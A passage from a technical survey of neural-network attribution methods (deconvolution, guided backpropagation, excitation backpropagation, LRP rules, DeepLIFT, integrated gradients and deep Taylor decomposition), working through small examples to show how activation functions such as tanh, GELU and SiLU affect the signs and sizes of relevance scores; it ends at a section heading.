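| Guided backpropagation | 2; 0; 0 | 2; −1 | 0; 2; 0 | −2; 2 |

Near input A, the function simplifies to 2x₁ − 2x₂, so raising x₂ lowers the class score. Deconvolution still gives x₂ a positive score and x₁ a score of zero, because it sends a signal through the inactive second unit.

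Guided backpropagation avoids that error. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active ReLUs and positive derivatives.

### Where the image enters the calculation

Deconvolution gives the same heatmap for both inputs in the table, and would for any other input, because the transposed filters are fixed once training ends and the rectification step depends only on the backward signal. If the backward pass starts from the class score instead of 1, the heatmap doubles for input A and quadruples for input B, but its pattern stays the same. For a purely linear classifier with weights w, *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels* (Koh, Samek and colleagues, 2016) writes the deconvolution scores as f(x)·w, where the image affects only the overall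 scale.

Max-pooling changes this. Suppose the first two hidden units feed a max-pooling step, and its output has a weight of 2:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁)) − ReLU(x₂)

The class scores for inputs A and B remain 2 and 4. But now the switch sends the signal to the first unit for input A and to the second for input B. The deconvolution heatmaps become (2, −1) and (−2, 2), the same as the guided backpropagation heatmaps.

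Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain this match in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They observe that the largest value in a patch usually comes from an active unit, so following the switches has roughly the same effect as checking z. The effects differ when a patch contains several active units or none. Nie et al. suspect that these differences cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution heatmaps.

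They also prove that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whatever the class, in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and many filters. It adds up the filters that responded positively to each patch, and these resemble the patch slightly on average, so the sum of many of them looks like the patch. Deconvolution without pooling adds up filters whether or not they responded, and the result is noise. With max-pooling, deconvolution also approximately recovers the image.

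The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, but they show a similar effect. Nie and colleagues found that, for a picture of a tabby cat, each method gave almost the same heatmap on a trained VGG-16 whichever class score it started from. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) kept the switches and ReLU states from one image but started from a random unit, or a random mixture of all units, instead of the most active one. The resulting picture barely changed, especially when they started from deep layers.

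Nie and colleagues conclude that both methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decision, which seems too strong for deconvolution. When Koh and colleagues replaced the pixels that deconvolution scored highest with random colours, the average class score fell from 10.20 to 5.68, but it fell only to 7.73 when they replaced an equal number of pixels along the objects' outlines. The heatmaps can therefore locate pixels that matter, but they don't explain much about why the network chose one class over another.

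### Networks without pooling

Samek and colleagues demonstrated deconvolution's dependence on pooling switches using a network without pooling layers, trained on MNIST digits. For several images of a "3", some slightly rotated, the LRP heatmaps followed the strokes of each digit, but the deconvolution heatmaps did not adapt to the image.

They also started the backward pass from the score for "9". LRP marked the gap at the upper left of the "3", where a "9" would have a stroke closing its loop, as evidence against "9". It marked the gap at the lower left as evidence for "9". Deconvolution could not show evidence against "9" because rectification removes negative signals. The conclusion follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on this handful of digits, which only illustrate it. The plain gradient would also have adapted to each digit if the network used ReLU, because it depends on which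 units are active.

Springenberg and colleagues had the same problem with a larger network. They had found that convolutions with a stride of two, which move the filter two positions at a time, could replace max-pooling without loss of accuracy on several benchmarks. They trained a network with twelve convolutional layers, all with ReLU, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because the network had no max-pooling, there were no switches to record, and they could run deconvolution without an input image.

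This gave clear patterns in the first three layers, one per filter, but no recognisable structure in higher layers. Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to one fairly specific pattern, which its weights can reveal, while a higher unit responds to many different-looking patterns, so no single picture represents it. For a higher unit, one has to show what activated it in a particular image, which requires information from that image.

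Guided backpropagation gets this information from the pattern of active ReLUs. To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling after training, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution "fails completely in the absence of switches". They acknowledge that adding pooling to a trained network might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. They judged both comparisons by eye, and the results of Nie and colleagues suggest that a clean picture may partly be a copy of the photograph.

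### Can one adapt the method to other networks?

Samek and colleagues suggested that one could adapt deconvolution to other networks, and the evidence supports this for the pooling step. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used pooling that picks a value from each patch at random, with larger values more likely. They recorded the random choices as switches, and the reconstructions looked similar to those with max-pooling. Average pooling, however, gave a reconstruction "with no discernible structure". This makes sense because averaging doesn't select a position for a switch to record.

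Mahendran and Vedaldi tried sending the signal to the centre of each patch instead of to the maximum. They ran eight combinations of pooling and ReLU rules on one picture of a trilobite. Using the true switches made the results slightly clearer, but rectifying the backward signal mattered more. With guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, the trilobite was easy to recognise even without switches. They also report that reversing local normalisation properly, instead of ignoring it as deconvolution does, makes little difference.

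All of these adaptations keep ReLU. Changing the activation function is harder, because the rectification step relies on ReLU outputs never being negative. A negative signal means that raising a unit's output would lower the class score. When the output is positive, the unit counts against the class, so dropping the signal removes negative evidence. If the activation function allows negative outputs, a unit with a negative signal can instead count in favour of the class, and the same step would remove that evidence.

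Suppose the example unit uses tanh and feeds the class score with a weight of −2. For input B it outputs −0.964, which adds 1.93 to the score. The backward signal arriving at the unit is −2, and both deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard it because it is negative, so they lose a large piece of positive evidence. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) writes tanh as a soft switch between +1 and −1. On that view, a strongly negative tanh unit is not "off" like an inactive ReLU, and guided backpropagation's test for z > 0 has no clear meaning either.

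*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proposes a rule that passes the signal on if the product of the unit's output and the signal exceeds a threshold, and proves that deconvolution and guided backpropagation are special cases. The proofs rely on ReLU outputs never being negative. Tanh outputs can be negative, so the general rule can give different results from the two older ones. In the example, the output is −0.964 and the signal is −2, so their product is positive and a rule based on the product would keep the signal. Using the product looks like a more sensible way to extend guided backpropagation to tanh than rectifying the signal alone, though it is no longer the same method.

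Another idea is to pass the backward signal through the network's own activation function, as deconvolution does with ReLU. With tanh, the pattern of the heatmap would then depend on whether the backward pass starts from 1 or from the class score, because tanh does not scale in proportion to its input. Doubling a signal doubles its ReLU, but tanh(2) is 0.964 and tanh(4) is 0.999.

Leaky ReLU causes less trouble. Its negative outputs are so small that treating such units as inactive usually loses little, although many small losses can add up. (Springenberg and colleagues trained one network with leaky ReLU, but the ImageNet network they visualised used ordinary ReLU.)

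GELU's slope can also be negative. At z = −2 it is about −0.085, so a positive signal from the layer above becomes negative as it passes through the unit. The result therefore depends on whether the method rectifies the signal before or after this step, whereas the order makes no difference for ReLU because its slope is never negative.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) presents a method that changes the backward pass for smooth units. It treats GELU as z times a gate Φ(z), and SiLU as z times a gate σ(z), then multiplies the backward signal by the gate instead of the true derivative. A parameter controls how sharply the gate closes. With that parameter set to 1, the GELU gate at z = −2 is 0.023, so the signal shrinks but keeps its sign. Because the method does not rectify the signal, it is better described as a modified gradient than as deconvolution for GELU networks.

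The claim of Samek and colleagues is therefore true in the weak sense that one can write a backward rule for almost any network. Some of the alternatives for pooling also work in practice. Activation functions with negative outputs allow several possible rules, which give different heatmaps, and the original argument for rectification supports none of them.

Even for ReLU networks, deconvolution and guided backpropagation leave open which ReLUs should use the modified backward rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries two versions of each method, one that changes the rule at every ReLU and one that changes it only in the convolutional layers. Guided Grad-CAM involves the same choice because it multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) explains.

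### An input that matters but scores zero

A network made entirely of ReLUs can still defeat both methods. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). Lowering x₂ to 0 would raise the output to 2, so x₂ matters. In the backward pass, a signal of 1 passes through the outer ReLU and reaches ReLU(x₂) as −1. Both methods set this negative signal to zero, so the heatmap is (1, 0). The score for x₂ is also zero at every other input.

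This violates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the main text, they say the violation occurs because the methods pass signals only through ReLUs that are switched on. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution, which doesn't check whether a ReLU is on. The argument given here comes from their appendix and covers both methods.

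The example depends on x₂ having its own ReLU. In an image network, pixels usually enter the first layer through linear filters, and no rectification follows the last filtering step of the backward pass. A pixel can therefore get a negative score, as x₂ did under guided backpropagation for input A. But any hidden unit that only suppresses the class is treated like ReLU(x₂), so everything the network detects through that unit disappears from the heatmap. For example, an image classifier could rely heavily on a collar to rule out "wolf" without the collar appearing in the heatmap for "wolf".

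### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, also discard negative weights, but they state the condition under which their rule makes sense. Their method treats the backward pass as a random walk that starts at the output unit and repeatedly steps down to one of the units that feed the current one. The probability of stepping to unit j is proportional to aⱼwⱼ if wⱼ is positive and is zero otherwise, where aⱼ is the output of unit j and wⱼ is the weight of its connection to the current unit. A unit's score is the probability that the walk reaches it.

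If two units have outputs 3 and 1 and weights 1 and 2, the products are 3 and 2, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. This works only if no output is negative. Zhang and colleagues make this their first assumption, and ReLU guarantees it. With tanh outputs of 0.9 and −0.4 and weights of 1, the "probabilities" would be 1.8 and −0.8. Their second assumption is that a stronger output means greater confidence that the unit's feature is present. Max-pooling is not required, because every step uses the outputs aⱼ, which depend on the image.

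The first assumption also affects which layer the method can stop at. Image software often subtracts the average colour from each pixel, which makes some pixel values negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate layer and read the heatmap there, at a lower resolution.

For activation functions with a lower bound, such as tanh, they suggest shifting the outputs so that none is negative. Their formula adds the function's minimum value λ to each output. This must be a sign error, since λ is −1 for tanh and adding it lowers the outputs. In the tanh example, the printed formula gives probabilities of 0.07 and 0.93, which reverses the order of the units. Subtracting λ gives 0.76 and 0.24.

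The corrected formula always gives valid probabilities, but the shift changes what they mean. A tanh unit with an output of zero now gets a share, even though it contributes nothing to the next layer. GELU also has a lower bound, so the shift works for it too. A unit at GELU's minimum, near z = −0.75, then gets nothing, while a unit at z = −5 gets a share even though its output is practically zero. Leaky ReLU has no lower bound, so it can't be shifted this way.

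Excitation backpropagation also distinguishes poorly between classes. In one image with a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for "elephant" also covered the zebra. Zhang and colleagues fix this by adding an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose top-layer weights have the opposite signs. They then subtract its heatmap from the one for "elephant". This makes the negative weights that the basic rule ignores count against the class, though only in the top layer.

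## Does layer-wise relevance propagation need monotonic units?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can run on almost any activation function because it allows negative shares when it divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Excitation backpropagation also divides scores in proportion to contributions, but it turns the contributions into probabilities, so it cannot handle negative outputs. Whether LRP's scores are sensible depends on the rule used and on whether the activation function g never decreases and satisfies g(0) = 0.

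### Three rules for sharing relevance

Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a system of messages. Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ and sends a message Rᵢ←ⱼ to each of its inputs i. Relevance is conserved because a unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends must add up to the same amount.

These constraints do not fix the individual messages. If a unit is linear and has no bias, its output is the sum of its contributions, so each contribution is the obvious message. For other units, the basic rule rescales the contributions so that they add up to Rⱼ:

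Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j, and zⱼ is the unit's pre-activation. A bias also receives a share of the relevance. If the example ReLU unit, with weights (1, −0.5), had a bias of 1, it would output 2.5 for input A, (2, 1). The inputs would receive 2 and −0.5, and the bias would receive the remaining 1.

The ε-rule keeps the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

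The ε-rule multiplies the basic message by |zⱼ|/(|zⱼ| + ε), so it weakens messages most in units whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. On an ImageNet network, Bach and colleagues found that a larger ε gave coarser heatmaps with less negative evidence. They suggested that this weakening was the reason, but checked the explanation on only a few images.

The α-β rule avoids losing relevance to ε by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

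Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals, including the bias. For input A without a bias, α = 2 and β = −1 give scores of 3 and −1.5, while α = 1 and β = 0 give 1.5 and 0. With α = β = ½, which the 2015 paper uses to illustrate the formula, both inputs score 0.75, although the second one lowered the output. (Many later papers reverse the sign of β and write the condition as α − β = 1.)

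Suppose a unit has positive relevance and α = 2 and β = −1. If it has contributions of both signs, its negative messages are half as large in total as its positive ones. If it has no negative contributions, the β term vanishes and the messages add up to twice the unit's relevance.

Bach and colleagues consider the fixed ratio reasonable for ReLU units because these are active only when z is positive. For tanh units, the α-β rule can reverse the signs of the scores. For input B, (1, 6), the contributions are 1 and −3, and a tanh unit outputs −0.964. The α-β rule then gives the inputs scores of −1.93 and 0.96, even though the first input pushed the output up and the second pushed it down. The basic rule gives 0.48 and −1.45, which have the correct signs. The experiments in the 2015 paper avoid this problem because they use the basic rule for tanh networks and the α-β rule only for the ImageNet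 network.

### Where the activation function drops out

The rules apply directly to any unit with additive structure:

xⱼ = gⱼ(Σᵢ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ))

A unit that computes g(x₁² + x₂²) fits, for example, and for input A its contributions are 4 and 1.

The function gⱼ does not appear in the shares, but it affects the heatmap indirectly, because it determines the unit's output and therefore how much relevance the unit receives from the layer above.

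Max-pooling fits this form as the limit of a generalised mean:

M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here h is the p-th power divided by n, and g is the p-th root, so input i gets the share xᵢᵖ / Σₖ xₖᵖ. In a patch with the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, the 5 receives 62.5% of the relevance when p = 1, 83% when p = 2 and 99.99% when p = 10. As p approaches infinity, it receives all of it, as in backpropagation. Two values that tie for the maximum get equal shares for every p and half each in the limit, so LRP gives a natural result where the gradient does not exist. But in this limit, the relevance still jumps from one input to the other close to a tie.

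The derivation needs non-negative values. With an even p, the powers would give −5 more weight than 1, although 1 is the maximum. A ReLU before the pooling layer prevents this. After tanh units, one can still send all the relevance to the largest value, but this is a separate choice that does not follow from the limit.

Because gⱼ drops out, one can compute the shares even for non-continuous units, as the 2015 paper claims. But the same argument would apply to a unit that outputs 1 whatever its inputs are. For input A, the basic rule would give that unit's inputs scores of 1.33 and −0.33. The scores add up to 1 as they should, but they assign positive and negative relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output.

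Bach and colleagues' narrower claim, that contributions are a sensible measure for tanh and ReLU, needs a separate argument. They do not prove it, and in their discussion they leave open whether there is an analytical justification for making messages proportional to contributions.

### What monotonicity and g(0) = 0 guarantee

A short calculation for a single unit shows what the two conditions achieve. If the unit is the network's output and has no bias, the basic rule gives input i the score

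Rᵢ = g(z) · zᵢ / z

If g never decreases and g(0) = 0, then g(z) is at least zero when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative, so g(z)/z is never negative. Each score therefore has the same sign as the contribution, or is zero.

Setting input i to zero changes the pre-activation from z to z − zᵢ. Because g never decreases, removing a positive contribution cannot raise the output, and removing a negative one cannot lower it. The sign of a score is therefore always consistent with the effect of removing that input.

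For the first step alone, it would be enough for g to preserve the sign of z, the condition Chormai and colleagues settled on. Monotonicity connects the sign of a contribution to its effect. Suppose g preserves the sign of z, but g(z₂) < g(z₁) for some z₁ < z₂. An input whose contribution raised z from z₁ to z₂ then gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. This can happen with GELU and SiLU, which both decrease over an interval.

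The table applies the basic rule to input B, for which z = −2. An input's effect is the output minus the output with that input set to zero.

| Activation function | Output | Basic rule | Effect of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0; 0 | 0; −1 |
| tanh | −0.964 | 0.48; −1.45 | 0.03; −1.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | −0.06; 0.18 | 0.07; −0.61 |
| Softplus | 0.127 | −0.06; 0.19 | 0.08; −1.19 |

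Sigmoid and softplus are monotonic, but both of their scores have the wrong sign. Their outputs are always positive, so whenever the pre-activation z is negative, g(z)/z is negative and reverses the sign of every contribution. The sigmoid also outputs 0.5 when all the contributions are zero, and the basic rule divides up this 0.5 as if the inputs had produced it.

The guarantee covers only the signs of the scores. The tanh unit's first input has a score of 0.48, although removing it would change the output by only 0.03. The ReLU unit's second input has a score of zero, although that input keeps the unit off.

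The two conditions that govern the signs of the scores do not rule out absurdly large scores. Take a step unit that outputs 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and give it contributions of 2 and −1.99. The step function never falls and has g(0) = 0, but z is 0.01, so the basic rule gives scores of 200 and −199 for an output of 1. With ε = 0.01, the scores become 100 and −99.5, which add up to only half the output. A ReLU unit with the same contributions has scores of 2 and −1.99 under the basic rule, because it divides an output of only 0.01 in the same proportions. To keep scores in proportion, g(z)/z must also stay bounded near zero, as it does for ReLU and tanh.

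The guarantee also does not extend from one unit to a whole network. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (3, 2) the output is 1. The first hidden unit has a relevance of 3, all of which goes to x₁. The second has a relevance of −2 and contributions of 3 and −2, so it passes −6 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. The final scores are −3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The score for x₁ is negative even though setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Every unit in this network is a ReLU and satisfies the sign guarantee. The mismatch arises because removing x₁ switches off the second unit, while the backward pass treats that unit as permanently active.

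### What Bach and colleagues tested

The neural networks in the 2015 paper meet both conditions. One classifier of MNIST digits had two layers of 400 tanh units and reached 98.25% accuracy. Bach and colleagues then trained larger networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 units, some with ReLU and others with tanh. These reached about 99.2% accuracy. The basic rule without ε gave similar heatmaps for both kinds. For example, the heatmaps for both marked the blank space at the top of a "4" as evidence for "4" and against "9".

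They take this as a sign that LRP is "agnostic to the type of neurons in the network", but they compared only two types, and only by looking at examples. A more quantitative test used only a ReLU network. The score for the correct digit dropped quickly when they inverted the highest-scoring pixels first, and slowly when they started with pixels that scored close to zero. The remaining network was a ready-made ImageNet classifier, and they again judged its heatmaps by eye.

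The paper does contain a discontinuous model, though it is not a neural network. A bag-of-words classifier describes an image by how often its small regions resemble each of a set of reference patterns, called visual words. Bach and colleagues trained one to tell polygons from circles. For each region, the classifier ranked the visual words by similarity and gave weights only to the four nearest, with each weight half the one before. A slight change to a region can swap two ranks and make the weights jump. In the heatmap, polygons scored positively, circles slightly negatively and the background close to zero. Bach and colleagues describe the explanations as reasonable despite the discontinuity. Another classifier, for photographs, used a similar ranking and also gave plausible example heatmaps.

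This experiment supports less than it seems to, because the jumps are in h, not in g. The classifier adds up the weights of all regions for each visual word, so a region's weight is exactly its contribution to the sum, however abruptly that weight changes. LRP then divides a region's relevance equally among its pixels, so it never has to trace relevance back through the ranking. A step unit, by contrast, jumps after the addition, when several contributions together determine whether the threshold is crossed. The paper has no experiments on networks of such units.

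### DeepLIFT and the sigmoid problem

The wrong signs for sigmoid and softplus are easy to fix by explaining only the change in output from a baseline. Bach and colleagues recommend a version of this for the network's final output, subtracting 0.5 from a probability before explaining it. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea at every unit. It runs the network on the actual input and a baseline input, then shares out the differences between the two runs.

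Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Let z̄ⱼ be the pre-activation of unit j for the baseline and z̄ᵢⱼ the corresponding contribution of input i. The message is then

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) · Rⱼ

and the relevance at the top is the class score minus its value at the baseline. For a single unit without a bias and with a baseline of zero, this becomes

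Rᵢ = (g(z) − g(0)) · zᵢ / z

Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same formula if g is smooth. On the straight path from zero to the input, the pre-activation is tz, where t goes from 0 to 1. The score is therefore zᵢ times the average of g′(tz) over the path, and that average is (g(z) − g(0))/z.

For the sigmoid unit and input B, the scores are now 0.19 and −0.57. For softplus they are 0.28 and −0.85. All four signs agree with the effects in the table. The inputs of the unit that always outputs 1 correctly get scores of zero. Subtracting g(0) removes the requirement that g(0) = 0, but monotonicity is still needed, because (g(z) − g(0))/z can be negative if g falls. The subtraction also doesn't help with jumps. DeepLIFT still gives the step unit's inputs scores of 200 and −199, while IG gives them zero.

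### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues show that the ε-rule, if ε is small enough to ignore, amounts to gradient times input with one change. In the backward pass, g(z)/z replaces the derivative g′(z) at each unit. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses (g(z) − g(z̄))/(z − z̄) instead and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline at the end. Both methods therefore need only a small change to ordinary backpropagation. (The sample code in the paper adds ε to z without regard to its sign, so it would divide by zero if z were exactly −ε.)

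This leads to two equivalences:

- If all activation functions are ReLU, g(z)/z equals the derivative, so the ε-rule gives the same heatmap as gradient times input.
- If the network has no biases and g(0) = 0 for every unit, the ε-rule gives the same heatmap as DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero.

The first result greatly weakens the argument that LRP suits more networks because it uses no gradients. On a ReLU network, the ε-rule reproduces a gradient method, including its jumps at kinks. The α-β rule generally gives a different heatmap.

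Biases separate the methods even when every unit is a ReLU. For the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

the output at (2, 1) is 1, and the output at (0, 0) is 0.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

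LRP assigns the missing −2 to the two biases. DeepLIFT and IG both account for the full change of 1 but divide it differently. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and multiplies the averages, while IG averages the slope of the whole network. The chain rule does not hold for average slopes, so the results can differ.

Ancona and colleagues compared attribution methods by drawing 100 random sets of inputs for each example and correlating the total score of each set with the drop in output when they set those inputs to zero. They averaged the results over about 1,000 examples per dataset and repeated the test for sets of different sizes. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behaved very similarly, except in a recurrent network that multiplies the outputs of its units. LRP's ε-rule failed on MNIST networks with sigmoid or softplus units, where it concentrated the scores on a few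 pixels.

Ancona and colleagues suspect that this failure occurs because g(z)/z becomes extremely large near zero. That is plausible, since 0.5 divided by a tiny number is large. The calculation for input B suggests a second cause, because the ratio is also negative for every negative z and would reverse signs throughout the network. Adjusting ε can limit the size of the scores but does not correct their signs.

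They also prove that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs, unless the network behaves linearly. One number per input cannot describe how inputs interact. Satisfying the conditions on g therefore does not guarantee that a heatmap fully explains a prediction.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The argument from signs explains why some activation functions are risky, but it doesn't determine which LRP rule to use. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that this choice had been mainly heuristic and try to derive rules from calculus.

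A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a linear function with the same slope. To explain f(x), one looks for a *root point* x̃, a similar input for which f is zero, and gives each input the score

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

For an image of a building, an ideal root point would be the same image with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network is difficult. Bach and colleagues had warned that the nearest root may look identical to the original image, in which case the difference between them explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each unit, treating the unit's relevance as a function of the layer below.

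For a ReLU unit this is simple. One moves from the input x in some direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. The scores are then

Rᵢ = wᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R

and different directions produce different rules. For the example unit and input A:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²-rule | the weights, (1, −0.5) | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.2; 0.3 |
| z⁺-rule | only inputs with positive weights, (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5; 0 |
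| Basic rule | the input itself, (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2; −0.5 |

Montavon, Bach and colleagues want heatmaps that are conservative and contain no negative scores. The w²-rule and the z⁺-rule meet both requirements, while the basic rule does not. For non-negative inputs, the z⁺-rule is the α-β rule with α = 1 and β = 0. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), it is the same rule as excitation backpropagation. Ruling out negative scores assumes that no part of the input is evidence against the class, but Ancona and colleagues found such evidence in their tasks.

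The derivation needs more than monotonic units. It relies on ReLU being linear wherever it is active, which makes the linear approximation exact and leaves no relevance over. In a deep network, it also assumes that a unit's relevance equals its output times a positive constant, so the relevance behaves like a ReLU unit.

The theory also requires biases that are zero or negative. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) gives the main motivation as ensuring that the network outputs zero when all inputs are zero. Another reason comes from the z⁺-rule, whose root point multiplies each input that has a positive weight by 1 − z/z⁺. Without a positive bias, z cannot exceed z⁺, so these inputs shrink but never become negative. If the example unit had a bias of 1, input A would give z = 2.5 and z⁺ = 2 (leaving the bias out of z⁺), and the root point would be (−0.5,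 1), which no layer of ReLU units could output.

### The case against deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory does not justify the rules even for ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The Taylor formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input or on that region's edge. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. Since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, the permitted region may be tiny.

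The usual rules do not enforce this restriction. For example, one hidden unit might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another ReLU(x₁ − 1.2), with the input at (2, 1). The z⁺-rule moves to (1, 1) to find a root for the first unit, which also switches off the second. Units in higher layers may change as well, and so may the factor that links the first unit's output to its relevance, which is assumed to be constant.

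Sixt and Landgraf computed root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network with random weights and no positive biases. For each of the four rules they tried, some root points fell in a different region from the input. Some root points also had the same network output as the input, so they could not explain that output. These results are enough to disprove a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, they give little indication of how often trained networks are affected.

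Another objection is that root points can be chosen too freely. Sixt and Landgraf show that if a root point stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. This is a problem for a theory meant to improve on noisy gradients. If the root point moves with the input, its rate of change enters the formula. The theory barely restricts this rate, so they conclude that it can be used to justify any explanation.

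That conclusion applies to the theory as a whole. Someone who chooses the z⁺-rule in advance still gets a single heatmap, and its scores add up correctly because the shares add up to 1. But they can no longer claim that calculus singles out this rule.

Smooth monotonic units such as softplus would remove the regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer of the recursion would then add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how these derivatives behave in long chains. The same problem arises for tanh, so deep Taylor decomposition does not readily justify using LRP on the tanh networks where it was first tried.

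*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Montavon and Müller from the group behind LRP, still describes LRP as mathematically justified by deep Taylor decomposition. The paper also proposes a different foundation, which assigns relevance to complete paths through the network. The relevance of separate sets of paths adds up, and all paths together have a relevance of 1, which gives a clear meaning to the relevance of any group of units. However, many assignments satisfy these requirements, so the requirements are not enough on their own to choose one rule over another.

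*Playing the Network Backward* offers a justification for the α-β family, of which deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the case α = 1, β = 0. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. Play stops at inactive units, and the turn passes to the other player whenever a move follows a negative weight. A temperature setting determines how each player balances expected payoff against a preference for varied moves. At a temperature of 1, the equilibrium reproduces the α-β scores exactly. Other temperatures give different heatmaps, so the result reinterprets the rule more than it proves the rule correct. The proof again assumes ReLU units.

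## What changes when units are non-monotonic, multiply or normalise, as in transformers?

A transformer layer breaks most of the assumptions behind LRP. Its activation function is usually GELU or SiLU, and both fall before they rise. Its attention step multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and its normalisation step divides each value by a statistic of the whole vector, so neither has additive structure. Researchers have written extra rules for each of these operations. Most of the rules restore conservation by treating some part of the network as a constant, which means that part receives no relevance.

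### A score whose sign depends on the definition

Suppose the example unit, with weights (1, −0.5), uses SiLU. Input B, (1, 6), gives contributions of 1 and −3, a pre-activation of −2 and an output of −0.238. The basic LRP rule gives the first input a score of 0.119. But setting that input to zero lowers the pre-activation to −3 and raises the output to −0.142, so the score should be negative if judged by removal.

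This result is not specific to LRP. IG with a zero baseline also gives 0.119. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on from zero, is positive too.

For a single unit without a bias, each of these scores equals the input's contribution times the average slope of g over some interval of z, and the definitions differ only in which interval they use.

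| Definition | Stretch of z used for x₁ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | −3 to −2 | −0.096 | −0.969 |
| Gradient × input | −2 only | −0.091 | 0.272 |
| Basic LRP rule, or IG from zero | −2 to 0 | 0.119 | −0.358 |
| Shapley value | −3 to −2, and 0 to 1 | 0.317 | −0.556 |

If g never decreases, its average slope cannot be negative over any stretch. Every definition then gives a positive contribution a positive or zero score, at least for a single unit with g(0) = 0. SiLU decreases for z below about −1.28, so the sign of its average slope can depend on the stretch. All the scores in the table are calculated correctly. On its own, the first input would raise the output from 0 to 0.731. After the second input has lowered z to −3, adding the first moves z closer to SiLU's minimum and lowers the output.

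Such disagreements can matter even though the dip is shallow. Removing a positive contribution can never raise a SiLU unit's output by more than 0.28, but the score has no such limit. With contributions of 10 and −10.5, z is −0.5 and the output is −0.189, and the basic rule gives the inputs scores of 3.78 and −3.96. Removing the first input would raise the output by only 0.188. A ReLU unit with the same contributions would be inactive and give both inputs zero. In a SiLU or GELU network, large contributions that nearly cancel can therefore receive large scores even when the unit's output is close to zero.

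### The identity rule

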